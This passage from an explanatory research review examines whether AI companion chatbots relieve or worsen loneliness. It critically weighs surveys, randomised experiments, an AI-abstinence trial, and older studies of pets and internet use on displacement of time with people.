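Among people who used the app equally intensively, companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing on all three measures of companionship use. The coefficient was −0.48 for naming companionship as the main reason for using the app, −0.32 for the measure based on people's descriptions, and −0.27 for the one based on chat histories. The first is about the same as the coefficient for being single (−0.47). Heavier overall use of the app was associated with higher wellbeing, except in the chat-history analysis, which found no clear link.

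The gap was wider among people who used the app intensively and among those who confided in it most. Both patterns are tentative. They depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using the app, and neither was significant when the researchers identified companionship use from descriptions. The chat histories also did not confirm the pattern for intensive use.

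The study's figures do not clearly support Stanford HAI's account that people with small social networks fare worst. Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing to a similar degree whether people had few close friends and relatives or many. The estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28), so there could be a moderate difference in either direction.

Intensity of use did interact with network size. Close relationships were associated with higher wellbeing for everyone, but less strongly for heavy users, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human ties. The same results are also consistent with heavy use compensating for a small network. The coefficient linking intensity to wellbeing was 0.25 for someone with an average network, 0.36 (0.25 + 0.11) for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller, and 0.14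 (0.25 − 0.11) for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. Isolated heavy users were worse off than well-connected people but better off than isolated people who used the app less. This pattern would also appear if the more cheerful isolated people used the app more intensively.

The study found some evidence that low wellbeing came first. People with smaller networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size, and they confided more in it. Of the donated conversations in which users revealed a great deal, about 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Some users linked long-standing mental health problems to childhood trauma, which a chatbot could not have caused. However, single people were slightly less likely than those with partners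 to use the app mainly for companionship, which does not fit the idea that people turn to it because they lack company at home.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so their survey cannot show whether loneliness or AI companion use came first. Every participant had already chosen Character.AI, so the survey also cannot show how the app's users differ from people who never download it. In a 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that use at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing once they accounted for initial wellbeing and later use.

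### Users with different starting points

These results may conflict because the people who use AI companions have little in common. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who chatted with AI for social purposes, three quarters of them with general assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini. They used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group people who gave similar answers about how useful the AI was, how enriching the exchanges felt, how in tune they felt with it, whether they thought it could have feelings, and how close they felt to it.

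Sahandi and Banks found five groups, which they named by how people related to the AI. The table gives each group's average scores on scales from 1 to 7. "Connection through the AI" measures how much people said that talking to it made them feel close to others and cared for.

| Group | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | Connection through the AI | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.00 | 2.63 |
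| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 4.05 |

The people with the closest bond were the least lonely, which doesn't fit well with the view that companions are a last resort for people with no friends. But this group had only about 30 people, and their loneliness differed significantly only from that of the neutral and objectified groups. Across the whole sample, group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. It explained 34% of the variation in connection through the AI, but partly because the groups were themselves defined by how close and in tune with the AI people felt.

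Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and grouped them partly by loneliness. According to Sahandi and Banks, they found seven groups, including "well-adjusted moderate", "lonely moderate", "lonely light" and "fulfilled dependent" users. Some moderate users were therefore lonely, while others were doing well. Liu and colleagues could explain about half of the variation in loneliness, but the amount of use did not predict it directly. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of people's social networks and signs of problematic use mattered more.

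Not everyone starts using an AI companion because they are lonely. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of an AI companion forum on Reddit in which many users had not been looking for a companion when they started. They also cite a nationally representative American survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Lonely people were overrepresented in that group, but many others had done so too. Someone who gradually starts confiding in ChatGPT may have more friends to lose touch with than someone who installs Replika after years alone.

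The same amount of use could affect these two people in opposite ways. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest people. If companions comfort people who start out lonely and isolate some who do not, a panel model that estimates a single b for everyone will average the two effects, and the result may be close to zero.

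## How much a companion relieves loneliness, and for how long

Loneliness can ease for an hour and return the next morning. Psychologists distinguish state loneliness, which is how lonely someone feels right now, from trait loneliness, which is how lonely they usually feel. A companion might relieve one without changing the other. The UCLA Loneliness Scale usually measures trait loneliness, but researchers can reword its questions to ask about the present moment. Experiments can separate the two better than surveys because researchers decide who talks to a companion and how soon afterwards to ask about loneliness.

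### Pets and the sting of rejection

In their 2011 experiment on pets and rejection, McConnell's team asked how well people's lives met their needs for belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense of meaning, but did not ask about loneliness itself. Scores hardly changed among participants who began by describing their morning routine instead of a rejection, so there is no sign that thinking about a pet lifts people above their usual level when they have not just been hurt.

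The animal does not have to be the person's own. McConnell and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Brown and others, which first measured how readily participants saw human qualities in things like zoo animals and cars. Participants then recalled being either excluded or included, and some were shown pictures of dogs and cats. Among those who recalled being excluded, the pictures were most helpful to people who anthropomorphised most readily. The unfamiliar animals in the pictures could not do anything for the viewers, so the benefit must have come from what the viewers read into them.

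Brown's team could not assign people a tendency to anthropomorphise, and people who had it may have differed in other ways. A later experiment by McConnell's team avoided this problem by changing how owners thought about their pets. Some owners wrote about a time when their pet acted like a family member, and others about a time when it acted like an animal. Afterwards, the first group felt that their needs were better met. They also described their pets as more sympathetic and considerate, which statistically accounted for the difference in how well the two groups felt their needs were met. If seeing a companion as supportive is enough to bring relief, a chatbot that writes sympathetic sentences should easily provide it.

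These experiments lasted minutes. McConnell and colleagues also describe a 2001 trial that randomly assigned stockbrokers with high blood pressure to adopt an actual pet or not. Those who adopted one had lower blood pressure under stress. The trial shows that researchers can randomise pet adoption, but a smaller rise in blood pressure does not show that pets reduce loneliness.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

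The most direct evidence that chatbots quickly relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues. In one experiment, the team had people from a crowdsourcing site spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| How people spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
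|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The paper concludes that the chatbot relieved loneliness as much as another person did, and more than YouTube, but its estimates are too imprecise to support either conclusion firmly. Loneliness fell 3.7 points further with the chatbot than with YouTube. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of almost 5 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. The margin for comparing the chatbot with a person is 6 to 7 points, about as large as the drop in loneliness. The people in the human conversations were strangers from the same crowdsourcing site, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot relieves loneliness as much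 as a friend does.

The groups were not fully random either. Participants who could not find a human partner within a minute went to the chatbot that posed as a person, and the team analysed only the 37% of that group who believed it was human. Half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, although the results were similar when the team included them.

Participants had also predicted how they would feel. Those who talked to the chatbot and those who watched YouTube both ended up less lonely than they had expected, by similar amounts, so people may underestimate how much any distraction will help.

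A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested which features of a chatbot reduce loneliness. All of them talked to GPT-4, but the team gave it three different sets of instructions. As a caring companion called Jessie, it reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points as a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. It made no difference as a bot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Because the model was the same each time, the extra relief came from how it talked.

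Participants also rated how much they felt heard, for instance whether the chatbot had seen things from their point of view. Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12, and these ratings explained more of the difference in relief than ratings of how well the chatbot performed. But the team randomised only the chatbot's instructions, so feeling heard may not have caused the relief. People who had just cheered up may have given the chatbot more credit for understanding them.

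Asking people about loneliness and then asking again 15 minutes later may prompt them to report an improvement. To check this, the team ran another experiment in which 713 people rated their loneliness only after the conversation. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited bot, so asking twice does not fully explain the relief.

### Relief that comes back every day

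De Freitas's team tested whether relief builds up by asking people to talk for 15 minutes a day for a week to a version of the companion that remembered details from earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Among people who completed the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before each conversation and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six.

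The control group's average loneliness works out to roughly 36, almost the same as the chatbot group's level before each conversation. If the relief had lasted overnight, the chatbot group should have started each day less lonely than the control group, but there is no sign that they did. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business-school summary of the research, also describes the effect as temporary. In the chatbot group, 23% of people dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, so those who enjoyed the chatbot least may have been the most likely to quit. The results held up when the team included the dropouts.

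Two weeks of texting a chatbot did not produce lasting relief from loneliness in a trial of first-year students that UBC described. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 students to text another first-year student every day, to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or to write one sentence about their day. All completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start and on day 15. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam eased negative moods more than journal writing did. In Hepburn's *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li said a chatbot is "like a digital painkiller", which treats the symptom for a while.

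Li told Hepburn that the team had given Sam a memory, so that it could return to something a student had mentioned days earlier. Without one, Sam would have been a poor test of a companion. A stronger objection is that the paired students may have had a head start over Sam's users. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. They were also at the same university and in the same situation.

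The peer could also become a friend. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details, and 33% kept chatting in the week after the trial. Only 14% of the chatbot users kept chatting, and 3% of the journal writers kept writing. A student who has just met someone in her year can truthfully say that she lacks company less often. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a small addition to a student's human contacts, and unsurprisingly the addition improved scores more on a scale about human company.

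Li suggests that relieving loneliness may depend on giving support as well as receiving it. A language model rated about 2,000 of the trial's daily conversations. It rated Sam as more empathetic than the human partners, but rated students as less empathetic towards Sam than towards each other. This could reconcile the trial with De Freitas's experiments, if feeling heard relieves loneliness for an hour and having someone to care for relieves it for longer. It would also give pets an advantage, because a dog has to be fed and walked. But the researchers did not vary how much care students could give, so the difference in students' empathy may be a side effect of talking to a real person.

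With about 100 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from Sam. Two longer or larger experiments make a substantial benefit less likely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of Replika with word games and, according to De Freitas's summary, found no overall effect on loneliness. The other experiment varied how warm the chatbot was.

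### Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same model with a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that they could add to the model or subtract from it. Adding it made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show interest in a relationship, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers also varied the topic, so some people discussed personal matters and others discussed British politics.

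The warmer versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more per conversation than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale, but that benefit shrank over the month. People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation.

After four weeks, the chatbot's warmth had made no clear difference to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated benefit was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any real benefit is unlikely to exceed 0.1 standard deviations. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made no difference either. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

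The warmer chatbots did not reduce loneliness, but people became more attached to them. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. This sadness grew over the month, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Nearly a quarter of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that the warmer versions caused this in one extra person out of every 23. These effects were strongest at moderate warmth, close to that of a typical model released in 2025.

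Like the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, the main trial had no group without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues instead compared its participants with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. People who had discussed personal matters for a month were in no better emotional health than this comparison group. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

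### Less loneliness after giving up AI

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for either one day or fourteen. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks later, when everyone was free to use AI, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The difference was small, but it persisted after the abstinence ended, which has not been shown for the relief from a single conversation.

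People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving it up, but people who used it for more hours a day did not benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

The result has two weaknesses. First, 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, which had much less money at stake. The researchers obtained similar estimates after adjusting for this difference. Second, only about 3% of the conversations that participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether confiding in a chatbot relieves loneliness.

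### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Length | Compared with | When people rated loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, single conversation | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Just before and just after | Fell about as much as with a person |
| The same paper, daily conversations | 7 days | Daily questions only | Before and after each conversation | Fell each time, without building up |
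| Li's trial with students | 14 days | A peer or a one-sentence journal | Start and day 15 | Fell only with a peer |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | Start and end of the month | No clear difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | One day without AI | Five times, then two weeks later | Fell more without AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from when studies asked about loneliness. Experiments with positive results asked people how lonely they felt minutes after a conversation, while those with null results asked about their lives in general, days or weeks into the experiment. Both can be right, because a chatbot that helps for an hour will look effective in the first kind of study and ineffective in the second. Li's trial found both patterns in the same students. Their negative moods eased, but their scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale stayed level with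 those of the journal writers.

The comparison group matters almost as much. In De Freitas's week-long experiment, the control group's loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day, or more than 8 points between the first day and the last, although its members only answered questions. That fall was larger than the one after a conversation with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that daily check-ins may have felt like someone caring. Without a control group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the companion, and many accounts of people feeling better after a few weeks with an app have no control group.

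Novelty probably makes companions look more helpful in short experiments than in long ones. In the week-long experiment the first conversation helped most, and in Kirk's trial the extra pleasure of a warm chatbot faded over twenty sessions. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether the remaining relief would disappear after a year.

Finally, a companion can do little to reduce loneliness in people who are not lonely. Petrova reports that most of the students in Li's trial were not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for Sam to help, although the same students did benefit from a peer. According to Sasin, the loneliest people in De Freitas's experiments benefited most. Part of the reason is that someone who rates their loneliness at 10 out of 100 cannot drop by 20 points, but the result also fits Dunn's caution that companions may do more for isolated people than for students.

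### Whether relief spoils the appetite for company

A companion could relieve loneliness by helping someone go out more or by making it more bearable to stay in, so a fall in loneliness does not by itself show what happened to human contact. The second possibility is a worry if loneliness prompts people to seek company. McConnell and colleagues describe loneliness and rejection as signals that a basic need is unmet, and someone who gets that signal may respond by phoning a friend. If a chatbot quiets the signal without meeting the need, that person may never make the call.

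Psychologists call this kind of stopgap "social snacking", a term from a 2005 paper by Gardner and others for substitutes that tide people over when they lack good company. The term does not specify whether the substitute sustains people until they have company again or replaces that company.

Some experiments suggest that using humanlike products reduces the desire for human contact. Mourey, Olson and Yoon (2017), in *Products as Pals*, report four experiments in which such products partly satisfied the social needs of people who felt excluded. Excluded people usually try to reconnect, for instance by exaggerating how many friends they have. Those who had used a humanlike product exaggerated less, expected to need less time with people close to them and were less willing to help others. The University of Michigan's *Can humanized products like Alexa meet our social needs?* gives Siri and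 the Roomba vacuum cleaner as other examples, and a modern chatbot is far more humanlike than either.

The evidence from virtual agents is weaker. In *Social effects of a virtual agent are dependent on the users' personality*, Krämer and colleagues (2018) had 79 people interact with an animated character that either responded to them with suitable body language or did not. Overall, people did not feel more connected to the responsive version. Only those with a strong need to belong were less willing to take part in social activities after interacting with it. This effect appeared in just part of a small sample, so it may not replicate. Christoforakos and Diefenbach noted in *Technology as a Social Companion* (2022) that researchers had still not systematically studied the link between humanlike technology and social needs.

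These findings all concern what people said they wanted shortly after using a product. The studies didn't measure whether people saw their friends less that week. Much human contact, such as at work, at family meals or at a weekly choir practice, also doesn't depend on feeling lonely. Wanting company less would mostly affect the contact that people have to arrange themselves.

Even so, relief that vanishes overnight could reduce contact with friends. In the invented example below, a woman's loneliness is 20 points after talking to a friend and rises by 10 points a day. She phones a friend on the first evening it reaches 60. Talking to a chatbot lowers her loneliness by 6 points each evening, about as much as in De Freitas's week-long experiment, and the relief is gone by the next day.

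| Invented example: loneliness each evening since the last call | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chatbot | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 (phones) | – |
| With a chatbot, before talking to it | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| With a chatbot, after talking to it | 24 | 34 | 44 | 54 | 64 (phones) |

She now phones every five days instead of every four. Her average evening loneliness was 45 without the chatbot. With it, the average is 50 before she talks to it and 44 afterwards. Researchers who questioned her straight after each conversation would conclude that the chatbot helped slightly, while those who asked beforehand would conclude that it made her lonelier.

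The example assumes that she acts on her loneliness after the chatbot has relieved it. Someone who phones first and turns to the chatbot only if nobody answers would lose no contact. Relief might even lead to more calls if low mood keeps a person from phoning. De Freitas's idea of a secure base implies something like this, though there is little evidence for that part of the bond.

A chatbot could also change what people expect from company without satisfying any need. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Dunigan Folk, who worked on both the student trial and the year-long panel study, compared chatbots to "social junk food" in an interview with 404 Media. He thinks people may be giving up more rewarding conversations,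 though the comparison applies only to those who have someone else to talk to.

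## Whether time with a chatbot comes out of time with people

An hour with a chatbot has to come out of something else, such as sleep, television, work or an evening with friends. The displacement hypothesis is that much of the time people spend with chatbots comes out of time with other people, and that users end up worse off as a result. If someone spends C hours a week with a companion, the share of that time taken from people is (H(0) − H(1)) ÷ C, where H(0) and H(1) are, as before, the hours a week they would spend with people if they did not have the companion and if they did. If a man chats for five hours a week and sees his friends for one hour less than he otherwise would, the share is 0.2. If he chats only on the bus and in bed, it is probably zero.

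The share of chatbot time that comes out of time with people depends on what users would otherwise have done, so counting hours with chatbots cannot measure it. Heavy use would take no time from friends if it replaced television, and the share can exceed 1 if a quick answer from a chatbot replaces a long phone call.

### The same worry about the internet

Researchers first tested whether home computers displaced time with people in the 1990s, in a Pittsburgh project called HomeNet. From 1995, the team gave computers and free internet accounts to 256 people in 93 families, according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) covers 169 of these people, in 73 households, over their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more became less socially involved, lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this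 a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate with other people. The *New York Times* reported the findings on its front page.

Most of the changes were small. For example, participants' average local social circle shrank from 24 people to 23. Every family in the project got the internet, so there was no comparison group to show whether these circles would have shrunk anyway. The families also had unusually strong social ties at the start, and people who begin well above average on any measure tend to move closer to the average over time.

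Four years later, the same team reversed its conclusion in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002). When they went back to 208 of the HomeNet participants after three years, the harm had faded. They also followed 406 people who had bought a computer or a television in 1998 or 1999. In that group, internet use generally went with greater communication, social involvement and wellbeing. The benefits went mainly to extraverts and people with plenty of support, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse. The researchers called this pattern "rich get richer".

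One plausible reason for the reversal is that many more friends and relatives were online by the end of the decade, so people increasingly spent their internet time with them. The effects of chatbots cannot improve in the same way. As Zhang and colleagues point out, earlier communication technologies connected people with each other, whereas an AI companion can take up someone's social attention without connecting them to anyone.

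Social media revived the hypothesis that time spent on media comes out of time spent with people face to face. Hall and Liu reviewed the research in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (2022) and found very little direct or causal evidence that social media has this effect. They concluded that it most likely replaces other media. The University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022) reports that face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia was falling steadily well before social media appeared. Social media therefore cannot have started the decline, although it may have contributed later. Chatbot use may likewise replace other screen time. For example, someone who spends an hour on Character.AI might otherwise have spent it watching videos alone.

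### Time with a pet can also be time with people

Time with a pet can overlap with time with people. A woman can stroke her cat while she talks to her sister, and a family can walk the dog together, so ten hours a week with an animal may not reduce the owner's time with people. Recording how long owners spend with their animals would therefore be of little use for measuring displacement unless researchers also recorded who else was there. It is hard to talk to a chatbot and a person at once because both require the same attention and language. However, a dog restricts its owner's evenings and holidays because someone has to go home to feed it and take it out, while a chatbot can be used in any gap in the day.

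The pet surveys described earlier measured owners' contact with people but not how owners divided their day, so they do not show whether time with an animal replaced time with people.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether time with AI companions displaces time with people. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, using the same entry requirements as in their earlier study of the app. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using the app.

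Both surveys measured three kinds of engagement. Interaction intensity combined seven questions, including how long people chatted each day, whether chatting was part of their routine and whether they would be sorry to lose the chatbots. The researchers identified companionship use from people's stated reasons for using the app and a few keywords they used to describe their relationship with the chatbots. Self-disclosure measured how easy people found it to be open and personal with a chatbot. In the second survey, anyone who had stopped using the app scored zero on all three measures.

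People tended to keep using the app, and to use it in more personal ways over time. Those who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, and they confided in it more, whether or not they had originally used it for companionship.

The second survey also asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week. They chose one of six answers, from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours. Zhang and colleagues then linked the answers in three equations:

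- Chatbot engagement at follow-up = a × engagement at the start
- Time with people at follow-up = m × engagement at follow-up
- Wellbeing at follow-up = r × wellbeing at the start + c × engagement at the start + k × engagement at follow-up + n × time with people

Each equation also adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had been using chatbots, and includes a correction for dropout. If companions reduce wellbeing by displacing human contact, m should be negative and n positive, and their product is the size of the effect through that route. The coefficient k is the remaining link between engagement and wellbeing. The coefficients are in standard deviations, so an m of −0.17 means that people who engaged one standard deviation more with chatbots spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people.

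| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time with people (m) | Link between time with people and wellbeing (n) | Route through time with people (m × n) | Remaining link with wellbeing (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use, from descriptions | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The route through time with people was statistically significant for all three measures and the remaining link was significant for none, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with people mainly explains why heavier users had lower wellbeing. The sizes of the estimates suggest that it is not the main explanation. For interaction intensity, the route through time with people accounts for 0.02 of a total of about 0.08, or little more than a quarter. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, that route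 accounted for only about a sixth of the total, and the remaining link was −0.11 and statistically significant.

The difference predicted through this route is also very small in absolute terms, at 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly 0.03 points on the study's seven-point wellbeing scale. For someone who was a heavy user at the start, the predicted difference a year later is smaller still, because use carried over only partly from one survey to the next. Multiplying the three links (0.42 × −0.17 × 0.14) gives −0.01.

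### Which came first

The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether anyone's contact with people fell during the year. Suppose a man starts working from home in March, sees fewer people and uses Character.AI to fill his afternoons. By the second survey he chats a lot and sees few people, as he would if the chatbot had drawn him away from his friends. The equations would produce the same negative m in both cases.

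The equation for time with people also leaves out participants' initial wellbeing. Someone who was already depressed may go out less and chat more, which would also make m negative. Adjusting for initial wellbeing in the third equation does not solve the problem, because the second equation still counts the whole link between chatting and contact as displacement.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on measuring chatbot use and wellbeing at the same time. They simulated people's use at points between the two surveys by mixing their answers from both. Use was linked to lower wellbeing throughout, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This would be expected if low wellbeing at the time of the second survey partly led people to use chatbots then. The simulation also adds no new information about what happened between the surveys.

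The measures also don't quite match the hypothesis. Displacement is about hours, but only one of the seven questions on intensity was about time. Someone could score highly by feeling proud of their chatbots and out of touch without them. The question about people covered only contact in person, so a user who had swapped a visit for a phone call would appear to have lost contact altogether. Three of the six wellbeing questions were about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so part of the link between time with people and wellbeing is that people who see others feel less lonely.

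Of the original participants, 63% did not answer the second survey. About 60% of the original group had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who answered the second survey had been less happy at the start, had used the app less intensively and were more often single than those who did not. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, but the second average covers only the people who came back, so the fall is not evidence that the app made people unhappy.

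To correct for dropout, the researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and included a term based on it in their equations. This correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is unrelated to the outcome. The researchers used the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific, which may well be related to the outcome, since someone who fills in hundreds of online surveys may spend a lot of time at home alone. Among the people who returned, those with the lowest estimated chance of returning saw more of other people, so the study probably lost many of its more sociable participants, and its results may not apply to them.

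### Four weeks with a chatbot

The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab avoided some of these problems by assigning people to chatbots at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided 981 people among nine conditions, each combining text or one of two voices with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per participant per day.

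The conditions made no detectable difference to loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use, even though the conversations differed between conditions. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences in outcomes between conditions, and summaries based on it are out of date.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Displacement would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Participants with empty evenings probably talked to the chatbot for longer and may have socialised less for the same reason. People who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, also tended to become more dependent on it, and those traits may have existed before the trial.

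Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots reduce contact with people. De Freitas criticizes both this trial and Folk and Dunn's year-long panel for lacking a control group without AI. HomeNet had the same weakness. In all three studies, the evidence of harm comes from comparing heavier users with lighter ones.

### Two weeks without AI

In the experiment described earlier, Zhao and colleagues instead paid existing users to give up AI for either fourteen days or one. They recruited people who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend heavily on AI might have wanted more money and so stayed out. The fourteen-day group had 306 people and the one-day group 319. The one-day group was meant to have expectations about the experiment similar to the fourteen-day group's, and less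 reason to drop out than a group that gave up nothing.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Among those who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules. Zhao and colleagues compared everyone by assigned group, including those who broke the rules, so a complete break from AI may have a somewhat larger effect than they estimated.

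Participants answered five surveys during the experiment, and eleven short daily surveys about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working. The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
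| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people dealt with each day | 0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |

These effects are modest. A difference of 0.18 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Giving up AI had no clear effect on people's emotional state or general wellbeing, so any benefit was mostly confined to their social lives.

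The gap in time spent socialising grew by about 0.024 standard deviations a day. At that rate, it would have gone from roughly zero to almost 0.3 over the two weeks, which is why the trend is significant but the average gap is not. People may need several days to start asking others for help or arranging to meet them. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the gap would have kept growing or levelled off once the novelty passed.

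The researchers also asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed. About 42% reported an improvement, another 42% reported little or no change, and 9% reported a worse or mixed experience. Some of those who reported an improvement had sought more contact, and 8.5% of the whole group said they felt more present or genuine in conversations. An assistant on a phone can therefore make time with people worse without reducing the amount of it.

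Participants reported all the social outcomes themselves, knowing whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. People who have just spent two weeks without AI may notice their conversations more, or may report what they think the researchers hope to find. In the follow-up survey, the fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no clear difference in messages, sessions or time. These records covered only ChatGPT, and they may have been too few or too variable to show a real change. If they didn't miss a real change, people overestimated how much their AI use had changed, and they may have made the same mistake when reporting how many people they had seen.

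The follow-up survey also had no questions about contact with people, so although the fourteen-day group was still less lonely, it is unknown whether they were still seeing others more often. They felt more competent and more in control of their lives, but neither difference had been apparent when the experiment ended. Pride in having managed without AI could account for some of these answers, including those about loneliness.

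OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation but had no role in the design or analysis, and a sponsor would be unlikely to want a result that favours using its product less.

### Questions people used to ask each other

A fifth of the people in the deactivation experiment said they had never used AI socially. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the largest categories were practical guidance (29%), looking for information (24%) and writing (24%). These uses can still displace contact with people, since participants who gave up AI asked relatives for recipes and brainstormed with colleagues instead.

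Occasional substitution could add up. Suppose someone has ten conversations a day with ChatGPT and three of them are requests for practical guidance. If one in ten of those requests would otherwise have gone to a person, the user has about two fewer exchanges with people each week. Each exchange might have been brief, but Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that even minor everyday contact makes people happier and increases their sense of belonging. Asking someone about a recipe can also lead to a conversation about how the family is doing.

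People who had started using ChatGPT earlier benefited more from giving it up, but daily hours of use made no difference. If AI displaced contact mainly by taking up time, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. The results suggest that the habit of asking AI first may matter more than the time it takes, although participants estimated their own hours and all of them were already regular users.

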